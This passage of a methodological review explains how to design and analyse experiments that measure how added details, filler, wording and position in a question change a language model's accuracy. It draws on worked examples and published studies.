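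Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, doesn't measure how many facts the text states either, because a rare name can raise it as much as a new fact. Kim compared detailed and vague prompts by perplexity, but the prompts also differed in length, averaging 124 and 57 tokens respectively. Neither perplexity nor length shows which facts the vague prompts left out.

Another option is to ask people or a model to rate the prompts. Budagam, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy*, ranked five prompting methods by how much mental effort they seem to demand. From least to most demanding, the methods are:

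1. giving the model a role
2. asking it to think step by step
3. showing it three worked examples
4. splitting the task into smaller problems
5. supplying generated background knowledge

People assigned the levels after considering seven tasks, and Budagam and colleagues used a language model as a further check. This ranking suits their aim of finding the least demanding method that solves each problem. But the step-by-step prompt doesn't have to keep the role from the level below, so a change in accuracy between these two levels could come from adding the step-by-step instruction or from removing the role.

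### Three ways to add details

There are three basic designs:

- **Nested versions** form one series, such as the base, then the name, then the name and the country. With k details, the series has k + 1 versions.
- **All combinations** include every possible selection of the k details, from none to all of them. Each detail is either in or out, so there are 2^k versions.
- **Increasing amounts** add more and more of one kind of detail, such as one, two, four and eight irrelevant sentences.

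All three designs work best when every item appears in every version, so that the versions don't differ in how hard their items are. Statisticians call this a crossed design. They also use "nested" in another sense. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), repeated runs are nested within combinations of prompt and model because each run belongs to only one combination.

An invented example shows why the choice of design matters. Suppose a model has these accuracies on a large set of questions:

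| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| **No name** | 92% | 90% |
| **Name** | 91% | 86% |

If a researcher adds the name first, accuracy falls by 1 point, then by 5 more after adding the country, so the country appears to lower accuracy five times as much as the name. If the researcher adds the country first, accuracy falls by 2 points, then by 4 more after adding the name, so the name appears to lower accuracy twice as much as the country. Both sets of measurements are correct, and the total drop is 6 points either way.

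The reason is that the two details do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Let N be 1 if the question has the name and 0 if it doesn't, and let C do the same for the country. Then:

accuracy = 92 − 1×N − 2×C − 3×N×C

The last term is called the interaction. From the four accuracies, it is 86 − 91 − 90 + 92 = −3 points. Testing each detail only by itself would miss it, because the separate drops of 1 and 2 points would lead us to expect 89% accuracy with both details, instead of 86%.

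One fair way to divide the 6 points is to average each detail's steps over the two orders. The name's steps are −1 and −4, which average −2.5. The country's steps are −2 and −5, which average −3.5. This gives each detail half of the interaction. The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

The four accuracies are still needed alongside the averages, because the name's average effect, −2.5 points, isn't its effect in any actual question. When only a name is added, accuracy drops by 1 point, so reporting a 2.5-point drop would be misleading.

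A nested series is still a good choice when the details have a natural order. For example, an app might always collect a user's name before their country. A series is also a quick way to find out whether a fully detailed question is harder than the base question. But it can't separate the effect of a detail from the effect of its place in the series.

Giving each item its own random order of details largely solves this problem. With five details, each item needs 6 versions instead of 32. Averaging the change from adding a detail across many items estimates that detail's average effect over all orders.

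### Testing all combinations

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested every combination of a fixed set of optional texts before a single sum, "3+2=". Each prompt could start with one of seven short texts or none, followed by any combination of ten worked examples, five of them correct, such as "1+1=2", and five wrong, such as "2+2=3". They gave all 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts to Mistral 7B and gpt-oss-20b.

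Each prompt's score was the probability that the model's next token would be "5", divided by the same probability after the bare sum, so the bare sum scores exactly 1. Reading one probability takes much less computation than generating a full answer, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

A regression that added up the separate effects explained about three quarters of the variation in scores for both models. However, it predicted a score of 1.6 for the bare sum with Mistral and 3.3 with gpt-oss, although the true score is 1. A regression without interactions can fit most prompts fairly well and still be far off for the base prompt, the one that matters most when measuring the effect of adding a detail.

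Many of the interactions were between wrong examples. Lauziere and colleagues used a selection procedure that kept only the clearest effects. Of the remaining interactions between two wrong examples, 11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for gpt-oss were positive, meaning that the pair did less harm than the two separate effects would suggest. The invented example above shows the opposite.

One of the seven opening texts was a single underscore, which has no meaning in the task. It lowered gpt-oss's average score slightly but had no significant effect on Mistral's. These results all come from a single sum, so they illustrate the method better than they describe the two models.

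Lauziere and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which agreed closely with the simple regression, with correlations of at least 0.97. The two methods can differ when there are three or more details. With three, each detail can be added when neither, either one, or both of the others are already present, which makes four possible steps. The regression gives each step a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to adding the detail first, 1/3 to adding it last, and 1/6 to each of the other two steps. The formula printed in the paper inverts these weights and gives −5 instead of −2.5 for the name in the invented example, so averaging over the orders directly is safer.

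Testing every combination is practical when there are only a few details. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested every combination of a system-level setting and four manipulative elements in the user's message, using 2 × 2^4 = 32 prompts on the same tasks. The codebook study by Çelebi and Penczynski used the same kind of design.

With 15 details there would be 32,768 versions. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, offer a way to choose a much smaller set in which every version contains the same number of details. If each version contains three details, there are 455 possible versions, but 35 well-chosen ones are enough to include every detail seven times and every pair of details exactly once. When perfect balance is impossible, their algorithm looks for a set that comes as close as possible. They tried the method on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, using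 prompt components such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer.

This is a sensible way to find out which of many details deserve a closer look, but 35 versions are too few to measure all 105 possible interactions between pairs. Also, because every version has exactly three details, the results show whether one detail does more harm than another, but not whether either does any harm compared with the base. Adding the base version to the set helps with this, as long as the details' effects are roughly additive.

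### Increasing the amount of one kind of detail

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) kept a four-step proof the same length and increased the number of irrelevant rules around it. The proof runs from "if X0 then X1" to "if X3 then X4". The prompt states that X0 is true and asks whether X4 is true. The irrelevant rules, such as "if Y0 then Y1", are meant to use symbols that don't appear in the proof.

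The researchers tested 16 open-weight models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 irrelevant rules, using 20 prompts at each level. Doubling the number each time covers a wide range with only eight levels. Another part of the study includes four-step proofs with no irrelevant rules, a base version that the supermarket problems of Yang and colleagues lacked.

Nine of the 16 models never fell below 95% accuracy. Five first fell below it at 128 rules. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% at 32 rules, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% at 64 rules. For most of the models, testing stopped at the first level with accuracy below 95%.

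A threshold like this is easy to cross by chance. With 20 prompts, two wrong answers bring accuracy down to 90%. A model that was right 97% of the time at every level would have a 12% chance of making at least two mistakes at any given level, and about a 64% chance of doing so on at least one of the eight. But chance failures would be spread over all the levels, and five of the seven observed failures came at the last one, so the extra rules probably did make the task harder for some models.

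A more serious limitation is that in this part of the study, the correct answer was always "True". A model that answered "True" to everything would have scored 100% without following the proof. The study could have detected this by including some proofs with a missing step, so that X4 no longer followed.

The program also generated new symbols and rules for each level, so the prompt with eight irrelevant rules doesn't contain the four from the level below. Keeping the earlier rules and adding new ones would allow a paired comparison of the same proof at every level. In another part of the study, Islam and colleagues found two prompts where an irrelevant rule happened to share a symbol with the proof. A program can easily check for such overlaps before the test.

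Accuracy doesn't always move in one direction as detail increases. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) asked four Qwen 2.5 models whether each of 100 statements expressed a causal relationship. The prompts included no definition of causality, a brief one or a full one. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three answer formats.

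| Model | No definition | Brief definition | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | 44.7 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| 14B Instruct | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| 14B base | 77.0 | 68.3 | 76.0 |

In Katz's test, the brief definition lowered the 14B base model's accuracy by nearly 9 points, while the full definition had almost no effect. Comparing only the full definition with no definition would have missed this drop. Katz suggests that an incomplete definition may interfere with what the model has already learned about causality. Part of the drop could be chance, since the test used 100 statements, but it is still a good reason to test at least one intermediate level of detail.

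Answering "no" every time would have scored 63%, because only 37 of the statements were causal. The smallest model scored below that with no definition or a brief one, and its improvement with the full definition took it only slightly above.

Levels of detail that look like a series may not be nested. In another of Katz's tests, the models rated how technological a "virus" is. The shortest context was "The virus was detected", and the next was "The computer virus corrupted files and spread through email attachments". The longer sentence adds several facts but no longer says that anyone detected the virus. It also makes clear that the virus is a program, so the correct rating is higher. The 14B models' rating rose correctly from 1 to 9, so this series measures the benefit of task-relevant detail.

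### Building the versions

The first step is to list the facts in the question. In *GSM-AGENT*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model split GSM8K problems into the smallest facts that make sense on their own. For example, "She then sold half as many in May" becomes "Natalia sold half as many clips in May as she did in April". The question about the pens has three facts: a clerk packs 7 boxes, each box gets 12 pens, and the clerk then removes 9 pens. Possible additions should be split in the same way. "Emma, a 30-year-old clerk" adds a name and an age, so it should count as two steps.

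The base version needs enough facts to determine a single answer. One question in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (Hong, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) is to find the total inner volume of three boxes that each measure 5 by 6 by 4 inches on the outside and have walls 1 inch thick. The answer is 3 × (3 × 4 × 2) = 72 cubic inches. One of the paper's edits removes the walls and changes the question to the total volume, which is 360 cubic inches. This is a different question, so it can't serve as a less detailed version of the original.

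The next step is to write a fixed rule for inserting each detail. In the pens example, one rule could put "Emma," before "a clerk" and a comma before "packs", and another could put "in Kenya" directly after "clerk". Applying both rules in either order gives "Emma, a clerk in Kenya, packs".

Zhu and colleagues needed such rules because their models had to search a shared database for the facts of each problem. A question about "the bookshelf" would have been ambiguous there, so they gave every unnamed person or thing a name. Their rules are to:

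- keep all the numbers and the relationships between them
- change only what is necessary to fit the name in
- replace a person with the name, so that "a farmer" becomes "Marcus"
- give anything else an owner, so that "a bakery" becomes "Elena's bakery"
- use "they" unless the name clearly indicates a gender

The bakery rule produces a more detailed version because Elena's bakery is still a bakery, but the farmer rule doesn't because it drops the fact that Marcus is a farmer. In their example, it also changes "The farmer sells 20 chickens" to "He sells 20 chickens", which adds his gender. This doesn't matter for a database, but a study of added detail should use "Marcus, a farmer," instead.

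It helps to record what each insertion changes. Hong and colleagues list eight aspects of a mathematical question:

- the information it gives
- what it asks
- its numerical values
- the mathematical tools it requires
- the structure of the solution
- how it presents the information
- the final answer
- the form of the answer

They then define 44 kinds of change in a four-level hierarchy, which they call an ontology, and state that each kind alters only one or two of these aspects. An incidental detail should alter only the information. If it also alters the solution or the final answer, the result is a different item. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly calls a paraphrase that adds a criterion to instructions for rating texts "a different instrument, not a different prompt".

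Most of the 44 changes deliberately alter the task, for example by asking a further question or replacing a number with a variable, so the drops in accuracy that Hong and colleagues report don't measure the effect of incidental detail. A single kind of change can also add several facts at once. Their example of "detail elaboration" adds four: the measurements are external, the walls are equally thick everywhere, the material doesn't bulge and the boxes have no partitions. A nested series would add these facts one at a time.

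After inserting a detail, the researcher has to check that the correct answer is still the same. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write the altered questions and discard the ones that failed its own check. When people reviewed the rest, 33% were correct as written, 36% needed minor rewording, and 31% had serious errors or should have failed the check. Inserting a short phrase by a fixed rule is much less error-prone than having a model rewrite the whole question, but someone still needs to read a sample of the results.

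In a study of added detail, keeping only the questions that a strong model can solve would remove sound questions that a detail had made harder, which are the ones the study is meant to find. It is safer to apply the filter only to the base version of each question, or to have people check the answers. Zhu and colleagues kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve, which left 7,323. That filter suits their benchmark because they wanted to remove unsolvable problems.

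Each item also needs its own details. If every question is about Emma in Kenya, the results may depend on that name and country. A program can pick a different name and country for each item, as long as it uses the same name in the name-only version and the version with both details. Otherwise the second step would change the name as well as add a country.

The position of a detail in the text is separate from the order in which the researcher adds it. "In Kenya, a clerk packs 7 boxes" and "A clerk in Kenya packs 7 boxes" state the same facts, so any difference in accuracy is an effect of wording. If the country always comes at the start and the name always comes later, a difference between their effects could come from their positions. With three details in separate sentences, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each detail in each position once. But A comes directly before B in two of these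 orders, so using all six possible orders is better when there are enough items.

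## How can the effect of detail be separated from wording and length?

Adding a detail to a question always changes its wording and length too, so a single pair of versions can't show which change affected the model's answer. Researchers have to measure the effect of the detail across many wordings and compare it with the effect of control edits, which change the text in a similar way without adding the detail.

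### An example with four wordings

The accuracies in this example are invented. A researcher writes the same questions in four wordings and tests each wording with and without a country.

| Wording | Without the country (%) | With the country (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 87 | −3 |
| 2 | 86 | 82 | −4 |
| 3 | 92 | 91 | −1 |
| 4 | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| Average | 89 | 86 | −3 |

Each row compares two versions with the same wording, so differences in wording can't cause the effect. Adding the country lowers accuracy by 3 points on average.

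Suppose the researcher had tested only wording 1 without the country and wording 2 with it. Accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 82%, and the country would seem to cost 8 points. But wording 2 is 4 points harder than wording 1 even without a country. If A is the accuracy without the country and B the accuracy with it, then:

B₂ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (B₂ − A₂) = −4 − 4 = −8

The wording accounts for 4 points of the drop and the country for the other 4. (Adding the country before changing the wording would give 3 points for the country and 5 for the wording, because the two changes interact, as two details can.)

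There are 12 ways to pair a version without the country and a version with it in a different wording. The results range from −10 to +5 points, so an unlucky pairing could make adding the country look helpful. The 12 results still average −3, so mixing wordings at random adds noise but no bias.

The estimated effect of a detail is biased when the wording changes systematically with it. If a language model writes the question versions and uses longer sentences whenever it mentions a country, the measured effect of the country will include any effect of the longer wording. Testing more questions won't remove this bias.

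*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) calls the change of interest focal and the rest of the text non-focal. Researchers who compare existing texts have to describe the non-focal language and adjust for it, and anything they leave out can distort the estimate (omitted-variable bias). But the more fully they describe it, the harder it is to find texts that match except for the added detail. Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by writing matched pairs.

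### Five controls

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test each of several wordings with and without the detail | Dependence on one phrasing | The extra length, and wordings nobody tried |
| Insert the detail without rewriting the rest | Accidental changes elsewhere | The extra words and the altered sentence |
| Substitute a detail of the same kind | The effect of having any such detail, and most of the change in length and structure | Differences in familiarity and number of tokens |
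| Add filler of equal length | The effect of extra words | Anything the filler itself does |
| Keep the added text in the same position | Differences in distance from the question | Effects specific to that position |

Inserting a detail by a fixed rule is safer than having a model rewrite the question. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024), which studies changes such as making a text less angry, warns that bias in model-written text can cause a rewrite to change more than the intended feature.

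In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT and DeepSeek to switch sentences between active and passive voice and change no other words unless necessary. Both models often added synonyms, deleted content or altered the structure without changing the voice. Human annotators accepted only about 33% of ChatGPT's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's.

**Substitution** tests whether changing the country named in a question affects accuracy. Insertion tests whether adding a country does, which requires a version without one. If accuracy is 90% with no country and 87% with either Kenya or Norway, the drop probably doesn't depend on which of the two the question names. It could come from naming any country, or from the extra words. If accuracy is 87% with Kenya and 90% with Norway, something about Kenya matters, such as its associations or how the model splits the name into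 tokens.

Filler helps separate the effect of naming a country from the effect of adding words. "A clerk at work packs 7 boxes" is as long as the version with Kenya and adds only what most readers would assume. "A clerk, you know, packs 7 boxes" adds no fact, but it adds two commas and makes the question sound spoken. Neither is perfectly neutral, so it is better to use both.

Suppose accuracy is 90% on the base question, 89% with filler added and 87% when the question mentions Kenya. If the filler has the same effect as the extra words needed to mention Kenya, then naming the country lowers accuracy by a further 2 points. Texts with the same number of words don't always have the same number of tokens, and texts with equal token counts for one model may have unequal counts for another with a different tokenizer.

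**Position** is the easiest of these to control. The filler and the country should go in the same place.

A researcher could combine these controls by writing each item in four wordings and testing each wording as it is, with filler, with one country and with another. This makes 16 versions of each item. Comparing versions within each wording then shows whether adding a country changes the model's answers more than adding filler does, and whether one country changes them more than the other.

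### Do a few extra words matter?

Short filler has very little effect in the most direct test. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared filler such as "um" and "you know" with two kinds of typing error: replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and swapping two adjacent letters. It tested four open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks.

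When the edits affected 10% of the words, filler changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.1 points in the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Typing errors lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 8 to 28 points. They also add tokens to a prompt, because a model splits a misspelled word into more pieces. To test whether the extra tokens explained the loss, Zhu and colleagues gave 500 GSM8K problems with neutral padding of the same length to Llama 3.1 8B.

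| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4 |
| "Um" and "you know" | 63 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2 |
| Neighbouring keys | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that broken-up words, rather than length, cause the loss. This table is weak evidence for that, because the version with swapped letters scored higher than the padded version, and the version with neighbouring-key typos scored only 2 points lower than the padded version, about the size of the chance error in each score.

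The typing errors also did far less harm in this control experiment than in the main results, where the same model scored 51.8% with neighbouring keys and 42.0% with swapped letters. Those scores are 12 and 26 points lower than in the control experiment. The differences are too large to attribute to chance, so the control experiment may not have reproduced the effect it was meant to explain. Adding "um" was harmless across all four models and benchmarks, which is better evidence that a few extra tokens cause little loss.

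Another test in the same paper is a better model for studying detail. It used problems containing an irrelevant sentence and put the same kind of typing error in either the necessary facts or an equally long irrelevant passage. Errors in the necessary facts lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for errors in the irrelevant text. The amount and kind of editing were the same, so the difference must come from which part of the problem contained the errors.

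Moderately longer filler also seems mostly harmless. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested how well models process many separate texts in one prompt. Adding sentences such as "The sky is blue" raised the average length of each text from about 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates stayed broadly similar.

A name or country adds only a few tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain a drop of several points in a strong model. Filler controls matter more for stories and documents.

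### Thousands of words of filler

With much longer additions, the result can depend on the choice of filler. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put essays, blank space, or masked text between the facts of a problem and its question. The model cannot attend to masked text, but the text still takes up positions in the input. Accuracy fell with all three kinds of filler, so they concluded that length itself does harm.

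Their results for commercial models are less uniform. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 7.0 points for GPT-4o and 3.8 for Claude 3.5, but rose by 7.7 for Gemini. Some of the figures need checking, because Claude's scores on a task of adding variables are identical at all four lengths to its scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, which looks like a copying error.

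Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking isn't a fair control for length because it leaves a large gap in the position numbers, which doesn't occur in training. In a test of finding a code number in a long text, masking the filler lowered a small model's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it.

Liu also tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MMLU, the exam questions described earlier, with 4,096 tokens of text:

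| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| Masked text | 53.9 |
| Visible blank space | 36.0 |

The estimated loss from added length therefore ranges from under 2 points to 23, depending on the filler. Blank space did the most harm although it seems the most neutral filler, perhaps because thousands of spaces in a row are so unusual. Liu recommends visible neutral text, which seems right for most studies of added detail because the details are also visible text. However, the evidence comes from small models, and mostly from tasks that require finding a fact rather than reasoning.

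Filler must also leave the question with only one correct answer. In Liu's code-finding test, statements in the same format as the needed fact lowered accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, so even a careful reader couldn't know which code was correct. In shorter texts without such contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

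### Where the added text goes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, length and filler separately. They put a GSM8K problem at the end of the prompt or in the middle, surrounded by one of three fillers: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news.

At 64,000 tokens, with worked solutions as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they were at the end of the prompt but only 8% when they were in the middle. With neutral prose as filler, it scored 2 percentage points higher in the middle than at the end. Testing only one of these fillers would make position seem either crucial for this model or almost irrelevant.

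Other models behaved differently. DeepSeek V3.2 lost no accuracy when the question was in the middle of worked solutions, but lost 22 points when it was among unanswered problems. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30 points when the question was surrounded by neutral prose, so neutral text isn't harmless for every model. Each condition had only 50 problems, usually with one random selection, so small differences could be due to chance, but a drop from 96% to 8% is far too large for that.

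The models often answered the wrong problem. When the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the errors made by the first five models tested matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. This mistake is reasonable when a prompt contains many unanswered problems, because people normally put the question they want answered last. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy on problems placed at the end. They acknowledge that their results may partly reflect interference from other questions instead of position alone.

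Meaningless filler text before the answer can also improve accuracy when a model has to answer without written reasoning. The blog post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that counting text such as "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The model can apparently do useful computation while it processes the filler.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helps only when it comes between the question and the answer, not before the question. With its reasoning turned off, Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of a set of equation problems without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. If the control version has filler after the question and the detailed version names a country before the question, the country could look harmful only because the filler helped. This is probably less of a concern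 for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can already work through the problem before answering.

### Controlling the type of paraphrase

Researchers who test several wordings must choose which ones to use. Chataigner and colleagues wrote separate instructions for five types of paraphrase: new prepositions, synonyms, a change between active and passive, formal style, and African American English. They used MMLU and the social bias test BBQ to compare the resulting paraphrases with ones that a model wrote freely.

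Different kinds of paraphrase had opposite effects that don't show in the average. On BBQ, the paraphrases lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by only 0.12% on average, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. These are relative changes from a score of 41%, so each is less than 1 percentage point. They still matter, because a researcher who always adds details in formal language would mix the effect of detail with the effect of formality.

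The most striking results are less convincing. Substituting synonyms raised Falcon 7B Instruct's MMLU score by 6%, but its original score was 24.9%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the nine models, lost almost 12% on abstract algebra after changes of voice and gained 5.6% on econometrics after synonym substitution. These are two of the largest effects among 40 combinations of subject and paraphrase type, so they could be due to chance.

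When no paraphrase passed their automatic checks, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original text. This sensibly avoids faulty questions, but it understates the effects. If half of the items have no valid paraphrase and the true loss on the others is 6 points, the measured loss across all items will be 3 points.

Paraphrase types should suit the task. Changing a preposition matters little when "results of the competition" becomes "results for the competition", but in an arithmetic question, changing "rose by 9" to "rose to 9" changes the answer. Researchers who borrow a list of paraphrase types from another field therefore need to check it on the actual questions.

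### Changing the situation instead of the phrasing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compare paraphrasing with adding information about a situation, though they study preferences, not reasoning accuracy. They asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, for example which has a more interesting culture. They either told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or gave it no such context.

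For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significantly different choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the randomness setting did so in 8 of 150 (5%), the rate expected from chance alone. Comparisons between two named contexts were close to a substitution control because the context lines appeared in the same places, so extra length can't explain much of the differences in those comparisons.

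Preferences have no correct answer, so a different context can reasonably call for a different choice. These results therefore don't show that context would change a count of pens. Two of the six questions, on life expectancy and democracy, did have factual answers. Across the five models, choices differed in 31% of comparisons on these two questions and 40% on the subjective ones.

The study also suggests that a base version may not be neutral. Without a stated context, all five models leaned more towards richer countries than they did on average over all the contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that having no context is a kind of context. Similarly, a question that names no country may still imply one. A model could process "A clerk packs 7 boxes" much as it would process "A clerk in the United States packs 7 boxes". Adding "in Kenya" would then replace an unstated assumption as well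 as add a fact.

### An early attempt to separate the causes

In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) used a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can affect what. They divided an arithmetic problem into its numbers, its operations (such as addition), and its surface text, which is everything else.

The numbers and operations determine the correct answer, and the model's answer should depend on nothing else. A direct arrow from the surface text to the model's answer represents a mistake, and so does an arrow from the numbers to the model's answer that bypasses the correct answer. The second kind of mistake occurs, for example, when a model favours a number only because it is familiar.

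Stolfo and colleagues measured the strength of these arrows by changing one part of a problem at a time, as far as they could. For the pens question, the changes would look like this:

| Change | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same answer | 6 boxes of 14 pens, minus 9, is still 75 | The unwanted effect of the numbers |
| New numbers, any answer | 7 boxes of 14 pens, minus 9, is 89 | The whole effect of the numbers |
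| New text, same operations | 7 buses carry 12 pupils each, then 9 pupils leave | The effect of the surface text |
| New text, any operations | 7 pupils join 12 others, then 9 more arrive | The effect of text and operations together |

They then recorded how often the model's answer changed. A perfect model would change its answer whenever the correct answer changed, and never otherwise.

The method worked on models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. One version of GPT-3 changed its answer 17% of the time when the numbers in a two-number problem changed but the correct answer didn't. For three-number problems, the rate was 87%.

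Stolfo and colleagues couldn't change the operations without also changing the surface text. They could only measure the effect of changing both and compare it to the effect of changing the surface text alone, which gives a rough idea of how much the operations matter.

A more serious limitation for studying detail is that "surface text" combines detail, wording and length. Rewriting a problem about pens as one about buses changes the people, the objects, the phrasing and usually the length. The framework can still be useful if researchers divide the surface text further and change each part separately, as the five controls are meant to do.

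### What no control can separate

A country's name can't be separated from everything the model associates with it. "Kenya" may suggest a currency, a language, typical names and a level of income, and replacing it with "Norway" changes all of these at once. An invented country, such as Zarvania, would have few associations, but its strangeness might lead the model to treat the question as fiction or a puzzle.

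Without its associations, "Kenya" would be only a string of letters, so it isn't clear what its effect would mean. Researchers can ask narrower questions instead. To test whether currency matters, they could state the currency in every version and see whether the effect of the country shrinks. To test whether unfamiliarity matters, they could compare many countries that differ in how often people write about them. Such comparisons can support one explanation over another, but countries that people write about less also tend to differ from the others in income and language.

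Style raises the same difficulty. A formal question gives clues about the person asking it, so a model's answer may depend on those clues as well as on the words. Researchers can call this an effect of wording if they keep the facts of the problem the same, but they shouldn't claim that grammar alone changed the answer.

### Can people and models tell whether two versions are equivalent?

All these comparisons assume that the correct answer stays the same across versions of a question. A few percent of faulty questions can lower accuracy by a few points, so the share of faulty questions must be well below the size of the effect being measured.

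Human judgment is an imperfect standard for checking paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators judge whether 4,452 paraphrases followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The table shows how well two annotators agreed, measured by kappa. The last column shows how many paraphrases accepted by an automatic filter were also acceptable to people.

| Type of paraphrase | Kappa, ChatGPT's paraphrases | Kappa, DeepSeek's paraphrases | Filter's choices that people accepted (%) |
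|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 89 |
| Synonyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 67 |
| Active or passive | 0.51 | 0.33 | 43 |
| Formal style | 0.79 | 0.75 | 93 |
| African American English | 0.45 | 0.59 | 83 |

Human annotators judged more than half of the active or passive paraphrases that passed the filter to be faulty. But the annotators disagreed mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low kappa for synonyms doesn't mean that people rarely agree about meaning. None of the annotators had expertise in African American English, so their judgments of it are limited evidence.

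The filter compared meaning using a similarity score from a language model. This score can stay high after a small change with a large effect, such as deleting "each" from the question about the pens.

For reasoning questions, a better check is to have people solve the versions without seeing the expected answer. If several people get 75 with and without the country, the versions are probably equivalent for the test, even if they don't feel identical. If the answers differ, the researcher can see what the new text changed. A language model can solve every version for little money, but it may make the same mistakes as the tested model, so people should also check some of the versions it accepts.

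Ruling out a low rate of faults takes a fairly large sample. If people find no faults in 100 randomly chosen versions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a 3% rate would produce a clean sample of 100 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 versions without a fault.

People should also check the versions without the detail. If a wording is ambiguous both with and without the country, the ambiguity affects both accuracies and largely cancels out in the comparison. The faults that bias the result are those that appear only when the researcher adds the detail.

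## How should the results be tested, and how much data is needed?

A drop in accuracy is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than chance would normally produce. To check this, researchers need to compare the two versions of each item, account for items that share a template, and test more than one wording. Detecting a drop of 2 or 3 percentage points takes roughly 350 to 3,100 unrelated items, depending on how many answers change between versions.

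### Comparing the same items

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 items with and without an added detail.

| | Right with the detail | Wrong with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 850 | 50 |
| **Wrong without it** | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, because 50 items become wrong and 30 become right. Let b be the number that become wrong, c the number that become right and N the number of items. The net change is (c − b)/N, or −2 points, and its standard error is:

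√[((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / N] = √[(0.08 − 0.0004) / 1,000] = 0.89 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −3.7 to −0.3 points.

Someone who saw only the two averages would have to treat them as scores on unrelated sets of questions. The standard error would then be √(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/1,000), or 1.40 points, and the interval would run from about −4.7 to +0.7. Because that interval includes zero, a real drop could be mistaken for chance. This second calculation is less precise because it does not account for most items being easy in both versions or hard in both.

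The interval depends on how many items changed in total, as well as on the net change. If 100 items had become wrong and 80 had become right, accuracy would still have fallen by 2 points, but the interval would run from −4.6 to +0.6.

McNemar's test, the paired test that Karim and colleagues used, depends only on the 80 items that changed. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 happens by chance about 3% of the time.

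In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test to check whether compressing a model had made it less accurate. They calculate that if accuracy is near 50% and about 10% of answers change, treating the scores as unrelated makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a drop of only 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They tested only for drops, but a study of added detail should test for changes in both directions, because a detail can also raise accuracy.

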